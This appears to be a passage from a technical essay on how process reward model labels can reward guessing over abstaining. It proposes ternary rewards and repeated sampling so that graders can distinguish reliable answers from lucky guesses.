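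Now suppose it instead writes "I'll give my best guess", and guesses are right 10% of the time. The expected soft label is 0.1, and the hard label is 1 if any guess is right. A PRM trained on these labels would therefore favour guessing at the step where the model decides whether to guess. Trace F has the same problem if the answer key still contains the original answer of 3, because no continuation that declines can match it.

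Developers could fix this by writing "cannot be determined" in the answer key for unanswerable questions. For questions that the model might not know, they could score each continuation with a ternary reward: 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. A guess with a 10% chance of being right would then average 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, which is worse than declining. Both remedies change how outcomes are scored, and they would work just as well in a reward for the whole response.

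### A grader can't read a model's reliability from one trace

Labels from humans or a model judge avoid the problem with answer keys but have a different limit, though this is also an argument rather than an experimental finding. Information missing from a question is missing for every model, which may be why one HumblePRM reward model could help both Qwen and Gemma.

A grader can't tell from a question whether a model knows the answer. Suppose two models are asked where a minor official was born, and both correctly write "Ghent". The first gives that answer nine times out of ten. The second names a different town almost every time and happened to pick Ghent once. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, the first model should answer and the second should abstain. A grader with a single trace from each can't tell them apart, even with the answer key, because both traces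 contain the same correct statement.

Outcomes from repeated attempts can show the difference between the two models. In a group of eight attempts, the first model would get about seven right and the second about one, so TruthRL's ternary reward would discourage the first from abstaining and encourage the second to abstain.

A grader can still penalize a model for writing "certainly" when its reasoning offers no support. That could teach the model to sound only as confident as its stated reasons justify, but a model often recalls a fact such as a birthplace without giving any reasons, whether or not the memory is reliable. Developers would have to test the model repeatedly to label such a step well, and the label would then summarize outcomes.
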